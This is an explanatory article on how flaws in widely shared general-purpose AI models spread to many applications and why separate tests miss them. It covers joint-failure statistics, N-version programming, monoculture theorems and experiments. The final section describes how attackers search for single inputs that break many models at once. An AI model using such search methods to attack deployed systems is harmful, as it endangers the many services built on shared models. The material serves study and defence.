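# Shared flaws in general-purpose AI models and why they are hard to detect across applications

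## How one model's flaw can reach many applications

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data that can do many different jobs, such as summarising a document, answering a question, writing code or comparing job applications. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped guide. So a few providers supply the models and other companies build on them. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, estimate that millions of systems depend on these providers.

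A hospital's note summariser and a shop's refund assistant can run on the same model, even if the hospital and the shop have no connection to each other. A weakness in the model may then show up in both products. The link may go unnoticed because different people test the two products, and they test for different things.

### From training data to user

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on. A shared model is a foundation model that several applications use. An application is a product or service with a particular purpose and its own instructions, data, tools and filters.

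Adaptation is the work of turning a general-purpose model into an application. It can range from writing a paragraph of instructions to training the model further on thousands of examples (fine-tuning). It often includes adding a search step that fetches documents for the model to read, or a filter that blocks certain outputs. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between model and application. Davis and colleagues explain that, under the Act, building a general-purpose AI *model* into a product creates a general-purpose AI *system*.

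Simplified, the chain runs like this:

people's writing, images and records → curated dataset → training → shared model → adaptation → application → user

One large company may own the whole chain, or a different organisation may be responsible for each step. Whether a system counts as an application or a component also depends on who is describing it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees it as an application, a developer who plugs it into a product sees it as a single component, and the company that runs it sees it as a series of components.

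Per-application evaluation tests one application on its own task, with its own measure of success. The hospital compares summaries with patient files, and the shop counts refunds that went to the wrong people. Neither test covers any other application. Providers also test the bare model, but those tests leave out the effects of adaptation. Most of the effort seems to go into testing the bare model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

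### A hypothetical flaw: the lost "not"

A hypothetical shared model reads negation correctly in short texts, but in perhaps one long document out of several hundred, it treats "does not" as "does". The flaw and the three applications below are invented, though researchers have recorded real failures with negation in experiments described later.

| Application | What the document contains | What the application produces | What its operator probably records |
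|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summariser | A scan report, deep in a patient's file: "does not show a blood clot" | A problem list that includes a blood clot | An invented diagnosis |
| Contract search tool | A clause: "this policy does not cover flood damage" | A list of exclusions without the flood clause | A gap in the search results, if anyone spots it |
| Refund assistant | A long complaint thread in which a manager wrote "do not refund" | An approved refund | A breach of refund policy |

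None of these outputs shows that a word is missing. Someone has to check the source document to find the omission, and three separate teams have to do this and reach the same explanation. The contract tool's error is the hardest to notice, because a person reading a list of exclusions has no reason to think about a clause that is not on it.

### What adaptation does to an inherited flaw

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that all models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects. An inherited defect may not cause an application to fail, however, because adaptation can hide the flaw. Adaptation can also pass the flaw on or make it worse.

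A developer can pass on a model's flaw without any effort. The summariser's developer may only write instructions about layout and tone. Those instructions don't change how the model reads page 40 of a patient's file, so the summariser has the same flaw. Fine-tuning may not help either if the training examples are all short notes in which the flaw never appears.

Suppose another version of the contract tool splits each contract into single clauses before the model reads them. The tool passes every test because the model never receives a long document, but the flaw is still there and will surface when the developer feeds in whole contracts. Hiding a flaw is often a good thing to do. Bommasani and colleagues say that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the application takes proper precautions. Similarly, if the shop's software checks every refund against the manager's ruling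 before any money moves, the flaw does no harm there. But unless someone reads the log of blocked refunds, the shop also loses its only sign of the flaw.

Neumann and Singh use an imaginary workplace chatbot for mental health to show how a chain of components can make a problem worse. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal report. The error from the lost "not" could grow in a similar way if the summariser saved its problem list to the patient's file, where the next summary would include the blood clot as established history.

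Fine-tuning can cause flaws that ordinary tests miss. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment on language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as more reliable models.

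### What two applications can have in common

Two applications can have less in common than a whole model and still go wrong together. It helps to separate four levels, because the repair is different at each:

- The same model. Both products send their text to the same version of one model, and the lost "not" can appear in either.
- The same component. The models differ but contain a common part, such as an encoder, which turns text or images into lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses. If the encoder gives almost the same numbers for "clot" and "no clot", the later parts have very little to work with.
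- The same training source. Developers trained two models separately but on overlapping data, or trained one on the outputs of the other (distillation). A habit of skipping negations could come in that way.
- The same serving or product software. Serving software runs the model on the provider's computers and passes text in and out. A bug that drops words from long inputs would produce a lost "not" with nothing wrong in the model at all, and retraining the model would do nothing about it.

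A customer usually can't tell from the outside which of these applies. If *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) is right, an insurer that takes the obvious precaution of buying from several vendors still hasn't spread this part of its risk when all of them build on one foundation model.

In the experiments reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), systems that ran the same model failed together more often than systems that ran different ones. Whether different models came from the same vendor made no consistent difference, so the vendor's name is a poor guide to which systems will fail together. The effect of sharing a model was also fairly modest. One measure of how strongly failures went together fell from 0.43 with the same model to 0.38 with models from different vendors, so most of the association remained without a common model.

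### Systemic failures, joint failures and outages

A systemic failure is a set of failures in many applications with one common cause. A joint failure is several systems failing on the same person or input, whatever the cause, so it can occur without a shared flaw.

The lost "not" caused a systemic failure but not a joint one, because the patient, the contract and the customer were unrelated, and no single case made all three applications fail. *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven AI systems on difficult cases from real patients, provides an example of joint failure. All seven missed the same hard-to-see second fracture on one hip film, and every system failed 11 of the 32 cases. A shared flaw could explain the missed fracture, but so could the difficulty of seeing it.

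*FinGREAT* (2026), which compares 44 language models on passages from financial documents, leaves the same ambiguity. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from rival companies and were equally accurate on the task, shared 27 of the 43 errors that at least one of them made. The overlap does not show whether the cause is the training data, the models' behaviour or ambiguous passages. Separating these causes would require the kind of comparison that *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes for insurers, which replaces the shared component with a separately trained one, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much the errors still overlap.

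(A warning for anyone who goes on to the literature: *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses "systemic failure" for a person whom every system fails. Under the definitions above, that is a joint failure.)

An outage is easier to detect than a shared flaw because users can see that the model has stopped responding. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. Insurers also worry about this kind of loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure, and adds that a provider that withdraws a widely used model may change the risks of many businesses at once.

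Products with a shared flaw keep running and giving answers, so the flaw can be hard to notice, especially when several AI agents check one another's work. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that if all the agents have the same weakness, they reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks to a human supervisor like successful cross-checking.

### The International AI Safety Report's warning

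Section 3.1 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this concern as one of "single points of failure". A small number of models, mostly developed in the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Bengio and colleagues write that a fault in one model can spread to all the applications that depend on it. They add that because one model serves so many sectors, developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to understand and monitor all its applications, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. Fixing faults after release is also hard because it disrupts operations.

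The sentence about propagating faults cites three works of quite different kinds. "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, is a philosophical argument. In "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan prove mathematically that a group of decision-makers can choose worse overall when all of them adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them in isolation. Their theorem is about monoculture, meaning many decision-makers relying on the same model or very similar ones. It does not require any malfunction, so it is a slightly odd citation for a claim about spreading faults.

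Of the three works, only *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measured whether systems with shared components give bad outcomes to the same people, using fairness benchmarks. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, and the method of adaptation mattered a good deal. These results fit the Report's cautious wording, that faults *can* propagate, better than the 2021 claim that every adapted model inherits them. None of the three follows a known fault through products that people use.

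Sharing a model also means that when the provider fixes a defect, every customer who adopts the corrected version benefits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that providers maintain several families of models with different failure modes, which limits how much can go wrong at once.

The worry is older than these models. Computer scientists call a population of machines that all run the same software a monoculture, and Dan Geer and colleagues argued in 2003 that Microsoft's dominance had created one, putting the same vulnerabilities on most of the world's desktops. But an attack that works on one Windows machine tends to do much the same thing on the next, whereas the lost "not" produces an invented diagnosis in one application and an unearned refund in another.

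### Three obstacles to detection

A single operator may see too few failures to recognize the flaw. If the flaw affects one long document in several hundred, a hospital that checks a hundred summaries may well find no error, or find one and attribute it to chance. The shop and the law firm are in the same position, and each can honestly report that its product passed.

The symptoms also differ between applications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, notes that the consequences of a shared weakness depend on local safeguards and conditions. A team that searches other companies' error reports for its own problem will therefore probably not find a match, even when the cause is the same.

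According to Neumann and Singh, typically no one can observe all the components and interactions in even a single supply chain, and a shared flaw affects many chains at once. The hospital and the shop can't compare patient files with refund records, and the model's provider may never hear that either of them found a mistake.

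## What mathematics says separate test results cannot show

Suppose fifty applications run on the model that loses the word "not". One request in five involves a long document, and one long document in 400 triggers the flaw, so the flaw affects one request in 2,000. Each team tests its own application on 200 requests, a reasonable number if a person has to check every answer against the source. These figures are invented, but we can use them to calculate what each team can expect to see.

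### Why one team rarely sees the flaw twice

A single request does not trigger the flaw with probability 0.9995. If the requests are independent, the probability that none of the 200 triggers it is 0.9995^200, or about 0.905, so a team has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The chance of seeing it exactly once is 200 × 0.0005 × 0.9995^199, or about 9%, and the chance of seeing it twice or more is roughly 0.5%.

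Four or five of the fifty teams will probably encounter the flaw, and each will have one odd error with nothing to compare it to. The chance that at least one team sees it twice is only about one in five. The other teams will see no failures, but 200 clean tests let a team claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is thirty times the flaw's real rate. A team would need about 6,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

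Together the fifty teams ran 10,000 tests. The chance that at least one test caught the flaw is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or about 99.3%, and the expected number that caught it is five.

Pooling test results helps only if somebody sorts the failures by content, because real applications also make ordinary mistakes. If each application gets 2% of requests wrong for unrelated reasons, every team has about 4 errors to explain and the pool has about 200. The number of ordinary errors in the pool would vary by about 14 (one standard deviation) from one round of testing to the next, so the five failures from the shared flaw would not stand out in the total. Sorting the failures also takes work in the case of the lost "not", since the five may look unrelated until someone opens the source documents.

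The calculation also assumes that test requests resemble real ones. If all fifty teams test on short notes, the flaw never appears and 10,000 tests find nothing. (Researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small samples, with methods that a later section describes.)

### Ten systems with the same score

Suppose ten systems assess the same loan applicants, and each wrongly rejects 1% of them. If the systems err independently, the probability that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is effectively zero. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, all ten wrongly reject the same 1% of applicants, so the probability is 1%.

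Every system scores 99% in both cases. A reader could not tell from the ten test reports which case applied, because a failure rate does not show whom a system fails.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues define a measure that does contain it. In the terms used here:

joint-failure ratio = share of cases on which every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

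A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently, and 0 means that there are none. A ratio above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than you would expect from their separate scores. For the ten lenders, the ratio is 1 under independence and 10^18 with a fully shared flaw.

Even a ratio as large as 10^18 is hard to interpret without the raw count of joint failures. With ten systems and 1,000 applicants, one applicant whom all ten wrongly reject is enough to produce a ratio of 10^17. The highest possible ratio also depends on the number of systems and their accuracy. For two systems that each fail 1% of cases, it is 100. Comparing ratios between groups of different sizes can therefore mislead badly.

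Calculating the ratio requires a table with one row per case and one column per system, showing which systems failed on which cases. Overall scores are not enough. Bommasani and colleagues point out that researchers often lack such records, partly because of privacy. Some deployments also have no people in common, such as hiring systems in different states. Their alternative in these situations is to compare failure rates by social group, which needs less data but can miss an individual whom every system rejects.

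The medical summariser and the refund assistant also have no cases in common, so the ratio has no meaning for them until someone tests both on the same material, such as a set of long documents with a "not" buried in each.

As with the fracture that all seven systems missed, a high ratio may come from hard cases rather than a shared flaw. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and two unrelated systems each fail 10% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails 1% of all cases. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 1,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates gives one in 10,000. The ratio is 10, even though the systems share no flaw and simply find the same cases hard.

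### Why fifty systems can count as fewer than five

People often combine systems hoping that their errors will cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors, ρ, which is 0 if one system's error gives no information about another's and 1 if the errors always move together.

Let N systems each make an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the error spreads around its average), and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The covariance of each pair is then ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, of which there are N(N − 1):

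variance of the sum = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² turns the sum into an average:

variance of the average = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding systems shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/N towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

With N *independent* systems, the variance of the average would be σ²/N. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent systems that would do as well as the correlated ones:

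effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 50 systems with ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. Adding another 950 systems barely raises it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

| Correlation ρ | 10 systems count as | 50 systems count as | 1,000 systems count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 25 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

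*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same variance formula to language models that trade in financial markets. The measured floor was about half the variance of a single model, so by the formula above, even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about two independent ones.

The formula also works for plain passes and failures. If fifty systems each fail 1% of cases, the average number of failures per case is 0.5, whatever ρ is. A regulator who averages the fifty failure rates therefore gets 1% and learns nothing about correlation. But the standard deviation of the number of failures per case is about 0.7 if the systems are independent and about 2.3 if ρ = 0.2. When failures are correlated, they bunch together, so more cases have no failures and a few have many.

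Two systems whose failures are only modestly correlated can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each system fails on 1% of cases and the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.2, both fail on about 0.21% of cases, roughly 21 times the 0.01% expected under independence.

### Common causes in engineering

Reliability engineers faced this problem in hardware long before it arose in language models. They install spare pumps, valves and sensors so that one breakdown does no harm, but a flood, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance error can disable all the copies together. They call this common-cause failure.

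The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for shared causes of failure. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every copy, and that the rest are independent. If a pump fails on one demand in 1,000, two independent pumps would both fail on one in a million. With β = 0.1, the shared causes alone disable both on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Adding a third pump makes almost no difference, because the shared causes disable that one too.

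It is a strong assumption that a shared cause hits *every* copy, and an average correlation can't confirm it. If ten systems each fail on 1% of cases, with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between every pair, and the correlation comes entirely from causes that hit all ten, they all fail together on about one case in 500. But the same failure rates and correlations are also possible if no more than three systems ever fail on the same case. Correlations between pairs therefore don't determine how often all the systems fail at once.

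### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped to avoid common causes of failure through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, where a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red. The case for the method rested on the assumption that independently written programs would also fail independently.

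In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

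Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their separate failure rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The researchers also published how often each Virginia program failed together with each Irvine program, so the joint-failure ratio can be calculated for each of these pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If their failures were independent, less than one shared failure would be expected, so the ratio is over 1,000. For some other pairs it was close to 1 or even 0, and an average over all the pairs would have hidden these differences.

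Several programmers independently made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true on paper but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Other faults each appeared in only one program. One of these, which the program's 200 tests had also missed, caused 607 failures in the million runs, or about one in 1,650, which is close to the rate for the hypothetical missing "not".

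Voting still made failures much rarer. In figures the two researchers published later, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

### The dispute over the result

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They said the experiment's programming process was casual, its acceptance tests too few and its scale too small. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

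In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that a voting system compares outputs, so researchers should measure how often programs fail on the same input rather than count identical faults. The Los Angeles group had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence for its six programs. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, faults that looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson accepted that students are poor substitutes for professionals, but the rival experiments had used students too.

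Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led experiment that tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and rejected independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the results in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight was a co-author, so this was not an entirely independent replication. But John Kelly, one of the critics, was also a co-author, which makes the study hard to dismiss as partisan.

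People on both sides sometimes overstated what the two researchers claimed. Their result held for one small program, and they wrote that N-version programming might still achieve the reliability a system needed. They objected to safety calculations that multiplied failure rates together as if the failures were known to be independent.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with the method again now that language models have made programs easy to write. But if one model writes all the versions, they share an author, unlike the students' programs.

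### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

The harm described so far comes from errors that coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that harm can occur even when nothing malfunctions, and a small model of hiring illustrates why.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either human. If both choose the algorithm, they get the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

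If two firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second name on the shared list. It could instead use an independent human who is just as accurate as the algorithm. When the human and the algorithm have the same first choice, that person has already been hired, so the firm takes the human's second choice and on average loses nothing. When they disagree, the firm gets the human's first choice, who under the theorem's assumptions is better on average than a second choice. Independent advice therefore benefits the firm even when it is no more accurate, and a slightly more accurate algorithm doesn't make up for losing that benefit.

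Now let the algorithm improve until it exactly makes up for that loss, so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either kind of advice. Three quantities are enough to compare the outcomes:

- H₁ is the average value of the person a firm hires when it goes first with human advice.
- H₂ is the average value when it goes second with human advice, after a rival that also used a human.
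- A₂ is the average value when it goes second with human advice, after a rival that used the algorithm.

If both firms use humans, the total value of the two hires is H₁ + H₂. If both use the algorithm, the total is H₁ + A₂, because the algorithm has only just become as good a choice as a human. A firm using the algorithm is better at picking the best candidate, which leaves weaker candidates for the firm that hires second, so A₂ is smaller than H₂. Both firms are worse off than with two less accurate humans. If the algorithm improves slightly, each firm strictly prefers it whatever its rival does, and the total is still lower than with two humans.

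The loss may be small. In one example from the paper it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. It also does not always occur. Under one standard way of modelling ranking errors, sharing a ranking affects the result only through the ranking's accuracy. Under another, with 15 candidates, two firms can do better with the same ranking than with independent ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that when a loss does occur, it may be hard to notice because it can persist at a low level without any shock that would draw attention to it.

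The 2021 paper left open how much value could be lost when firms choose their advice selfishly. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that these firms still achieve at least half of the best possible total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice, as long as no hire has negative value. They call this "rather reassuring".

The guarantee requires, roughly, that each source of advice be more likely to rank any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. An algorithm that consistently underrates one kind of applicant breaks this condition. A weaker guarantee holds for biased advice, but it gets worse as the bias grows, and with unlimited bias there is no guarantee. The result therefore gives much more reassurance about random error than about a shared flaw.

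### What applicants gain and lose

These results concern the quality of the people hired. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) also consider the applicants. They model a market with many firms, where applicants choose among their offers. Each applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate. All firms use the same estimate under monoculture, while each firm makes its own under what the paper calls polyculture. In both cases, a firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate is above its cutoff.

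When firms share one estimate of each applicant, an applicant above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and chooses their favourite. When firms make separate estimates, a typical successful applicant gets fewer offers and often settles for a firm they like less. Successful applicants are therefore happier with their placement under monoculture, and applicants are better off on average.

When many firms share a single estimate, they lose more than in the two-firm model because they have no other estimates to correct its errors. If they make independent estimates instead, an applicant's highest estimate decides whether they get a job at all. Similarly, if pupils each take dozens of noisy tests and the noise rarely produces extreme scores, a strong pupil's best score will almost always beat a weak pupil's, even though any single test might rank them the other way round. The firms therefore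 collectively hire nearly the ideal set of people without exchanging any information.

Peng and Garg also question the idea that monoculture shuts more people out. In their model the number of jobs is fixed, so monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Some strong applicants whom independent firms would almost certainly have hired may miss out everywhere because of one unlucky estimate. The same applicants may also be more likely to get their first choice, so whether they should prefer monoculture depends on how much risk they can bear.

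This argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A similar limit applies to a college with 500 seats to fill, but not to a lender, who can reject any number of applicants, or to a medical summariser, whose errors don't create a place for anyone else. Peng and Garg also say that their results don't address biases that a shared algorithm could spread.

### Can training undo a shared blind spot?

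An obvious remedy for correlated errors is to train several models that err on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how well this can work when all the models have to learn from one dataset. They study models that give yes-or-no answers and measure the chance that all k models are wrong about a given person.

The baseline for comparison is a set of models trained on separate data. If five models are each trained on an independent dataset, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong about a given person, the probability that all five are wrong about that person is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

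Whether anything similar is possible with a single dataset depends on where the errors come from. If the data contain no example of some rare group, every model may reject its members, however many models there are. Suppose the group makes up one person in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 people misses it completely about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 people, and reducing it to below 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, pushing the chance of joint failure below a level γ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ), whatever the learning method.

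Errors can also come from chance events inside the training process, such as the random numbers with which training starts. Here the paper has better news, by a surprising route. A learning method is replicable if it usually produces the same model from two different samples, provided the random numbers are the same. That sounds like a recipe for monoculture. But if a change of data rarely alters the answer, most of the remaining error must depend on the random numbers, and those are easy to change. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about a person, with q below one half, and r the chance that a new sample changes the model. Then, with probability at least 1 − √r over the choice of sample, k models trained on that same sample with fresh random numbers are all wrong with probability at most

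(2q + √r)^k

For q = 0.1 and r = 0.01 this is 0.3^k, so five models are all wrong at most 0.24% of the time.

Replicable learning needs a great deal of data, with the amount growing at least about as fast as 1/r². Cohen and colleagues concede that splitting the data among the models is usually more practical. They also show that in some settings, two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

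An appendix covers the case closest to general-purpose AI, in which organisations fine-tune their own models from one pretrained model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that pretraining leaves a blind spot for some kind of case, and that no fine-tuning removes it. Ten organisations that start from the same pretrained model then all fail on that case with probability 10%. If each had its own pretrained model, the probability would be 10^-10. The appendix proves more generally that sharing a pretrained model never lowers the chance of joint failure, and raises it whenever the chance of error varies from one pretrained model to another. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally doesn't remove a blind spot that came from pretraining.

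The theorems assume that every question has one fixed correct answer. Cohen and colleagues leave text-generating models, such as the summariser and the refund assistant, to future work.

### The numbers that have to come from measurement

All these formulas take failure rates and correlations as inputs, and no theorem gives their values for the products that people use. The results depend heavily on those values. Pooling 10,000 tests gives about a 99% chance of catching a flaw that affects one request in 2,000, but only a 39% chance of catching a flaw ten times rarer. Fifty systems count as 25 independent systems if ρ is 0.02, and as two if it is 0.5.

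The correlation ρ also depends on the models' input, so it is not a fixed property of the group. In market simulations, Ross and colleagues found that adding language-model traders brought prices closer to the true value when the information was accurate. When every trader received the same misleading commentary, the pricing error in markets with only language-model traders was five to seven times the error with traders who bought and sold at random. A correlation measured under ordinary conditions may therefore be of little use for predicting how models behave when they all receive the same misleading information.

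Independence is also much easier to refute than to confirm. Knight and Leveson could refute it because their programs failed together often enough to count. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 million. A tester would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure to support even the claim that the rate is no higher than predicted. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

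In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two authors at the Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a shared model as a common shock whose effect does not average out, however many AI agents use the model. Their numerical values are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to data from deployed systems and markets "the central open problem".

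## Experiments that change what systems have in common

Researchers can start to tell a shared flaw from a set of hard cases if they build the systems themselves. They change something the systems have in common, keep the rest as similar as they can, and measure whether the systems fail on the same cases more often.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues varied what systems had in common for *Picking on the Same Person*, the paper that introduced the joint-failure ratio. They predicted that the more components a group of systems shares, the more often all of them will fail the same person. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the work predates most of the AI products that people now use.

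### Sharing training data

The experiments used three datasets about people: 1,000 German credit contracts, records of 21,790 American law students, and a US Census survey of 3.6 million people. For each dataset, the researchers trained separate models to predict different things. One census model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. Each person was therefore subject to several models with different purposes, much as a patient might encounter both a note summariser and a billing assistant.

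In one condition, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each model learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same dataset. The researchers averaged 25 runs for each sample size and repeated the comparison with four kinds of model, from logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) to small neural networks.

Models that learned from the same people generally had a higher joint-failure ratio than models that learned from different people, although their individual error rates were almost the same. In the law student and credit contract data, the gap in joint failures remained even when the samples were large enough for the error rates to settle.

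The census experiment had some exceptions, in which models with separate samples failed together at least as often as models with a common one. Very few people fail under every model, so a handful of cases can move the ratio a lot. The change was also mild, because even the separate samples came from one survey that asked everyone the same questions. Data that two companies collected independently would probably differ more.

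The census data also included race, which let the researchers compare joint failure for individuals with joint failure for racial groups. The group ratios stayed close to 1 while the individual ratios were higher, so an audit by race would have found little wrong.

### Sharing a model

The test of shared models used photographs of celebrities and two tasks, spotting earrings and spotting necklaces. The researchers built a classifier for each task in three ways:

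- From scratch: they trained a new network on the celebrity photographs alone.
- Fine-tuning: they started from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and adjusted all its weights (the numbers that training sets).
- Probing: they left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

Training from scratch produced the most joint failure, and sharing CLIP lowered joint failure compared with two separately trained networks. Both results went against the prediction. If a common model causes joint failure, probing should produce the most and training from scratch the least.

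Bommasani and colleagues suggested that the networks trained from scratch had learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had already been trained on a far larger and more varied collection. If so, sharing the narrower dataset made errors coincide more than sharing CLIP did. This conjecture would explain why sharing a good general-purpose model can sometimes make coinciding errors rarer.

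Among the classifiers that did use CLIP, the result was as predicted. Probing produced more joint failure than fine-tuning.

The researchers originally included eyeglasses and neckties too, but dropped both because the models made so few mistakes on them that nobody was misclassified on all four tasks. One very easy task can bring the count of joint failures to zero, even if the other systems constantly fail the same people.

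For text, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and hate speech. The datasets had no people in common, so they could only compare failures by whether a text contained male words, female words or neither. Probing again gave the highest ratio. Another method changed less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights, yet its ratio was about the same as with full fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The number of weights two applications share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together. All the text classifiers started from RoBERTa, so the experiment could compare ways of adapting a shared model but could not test whether sharing one raised the ratio.

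### Counting the inputs that break a group

Bommasani and colleagues counted ordinary mistakes. An attacker looks for inputs that *cause* mistakes, and an input that works on many products is worth more than one that works on a single product. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how many different inputs an attacker needs:

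systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of the group ÷ number of models in the group

A model counts as broken if at least one of the inputs breaks it. A low value means that a few inputs are enough to break the chosen share of models. If no set of inputs can do this, the value is 1.

Suppose a group has five models, A to E, and only three inputs break any of them:

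| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| P | A, B, C |
| Q | D, E |
| R | B, C, D |

Input P alone breaks three of the five models, so the value for a 60% share is 1/5, or 0.2. Breaking all five takes P and Q, so the value for the whole group is 2/5, or 0.4. If each model had a separate weakness, breaking all five would take five inputs and the value would be 1. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish these two groups, because every model in both can be broken.

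Nobody can list all the inputs that break a real language model, so the researchers have to search. Their procedure looks for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. In the toy case, the search might find R first, which leaves models A and E. No single input breaks both, so the search ends with three inputs and a value of 0.6. If it never finds Q, it can't break E, and the researchers record a value of 1 for the whole group.

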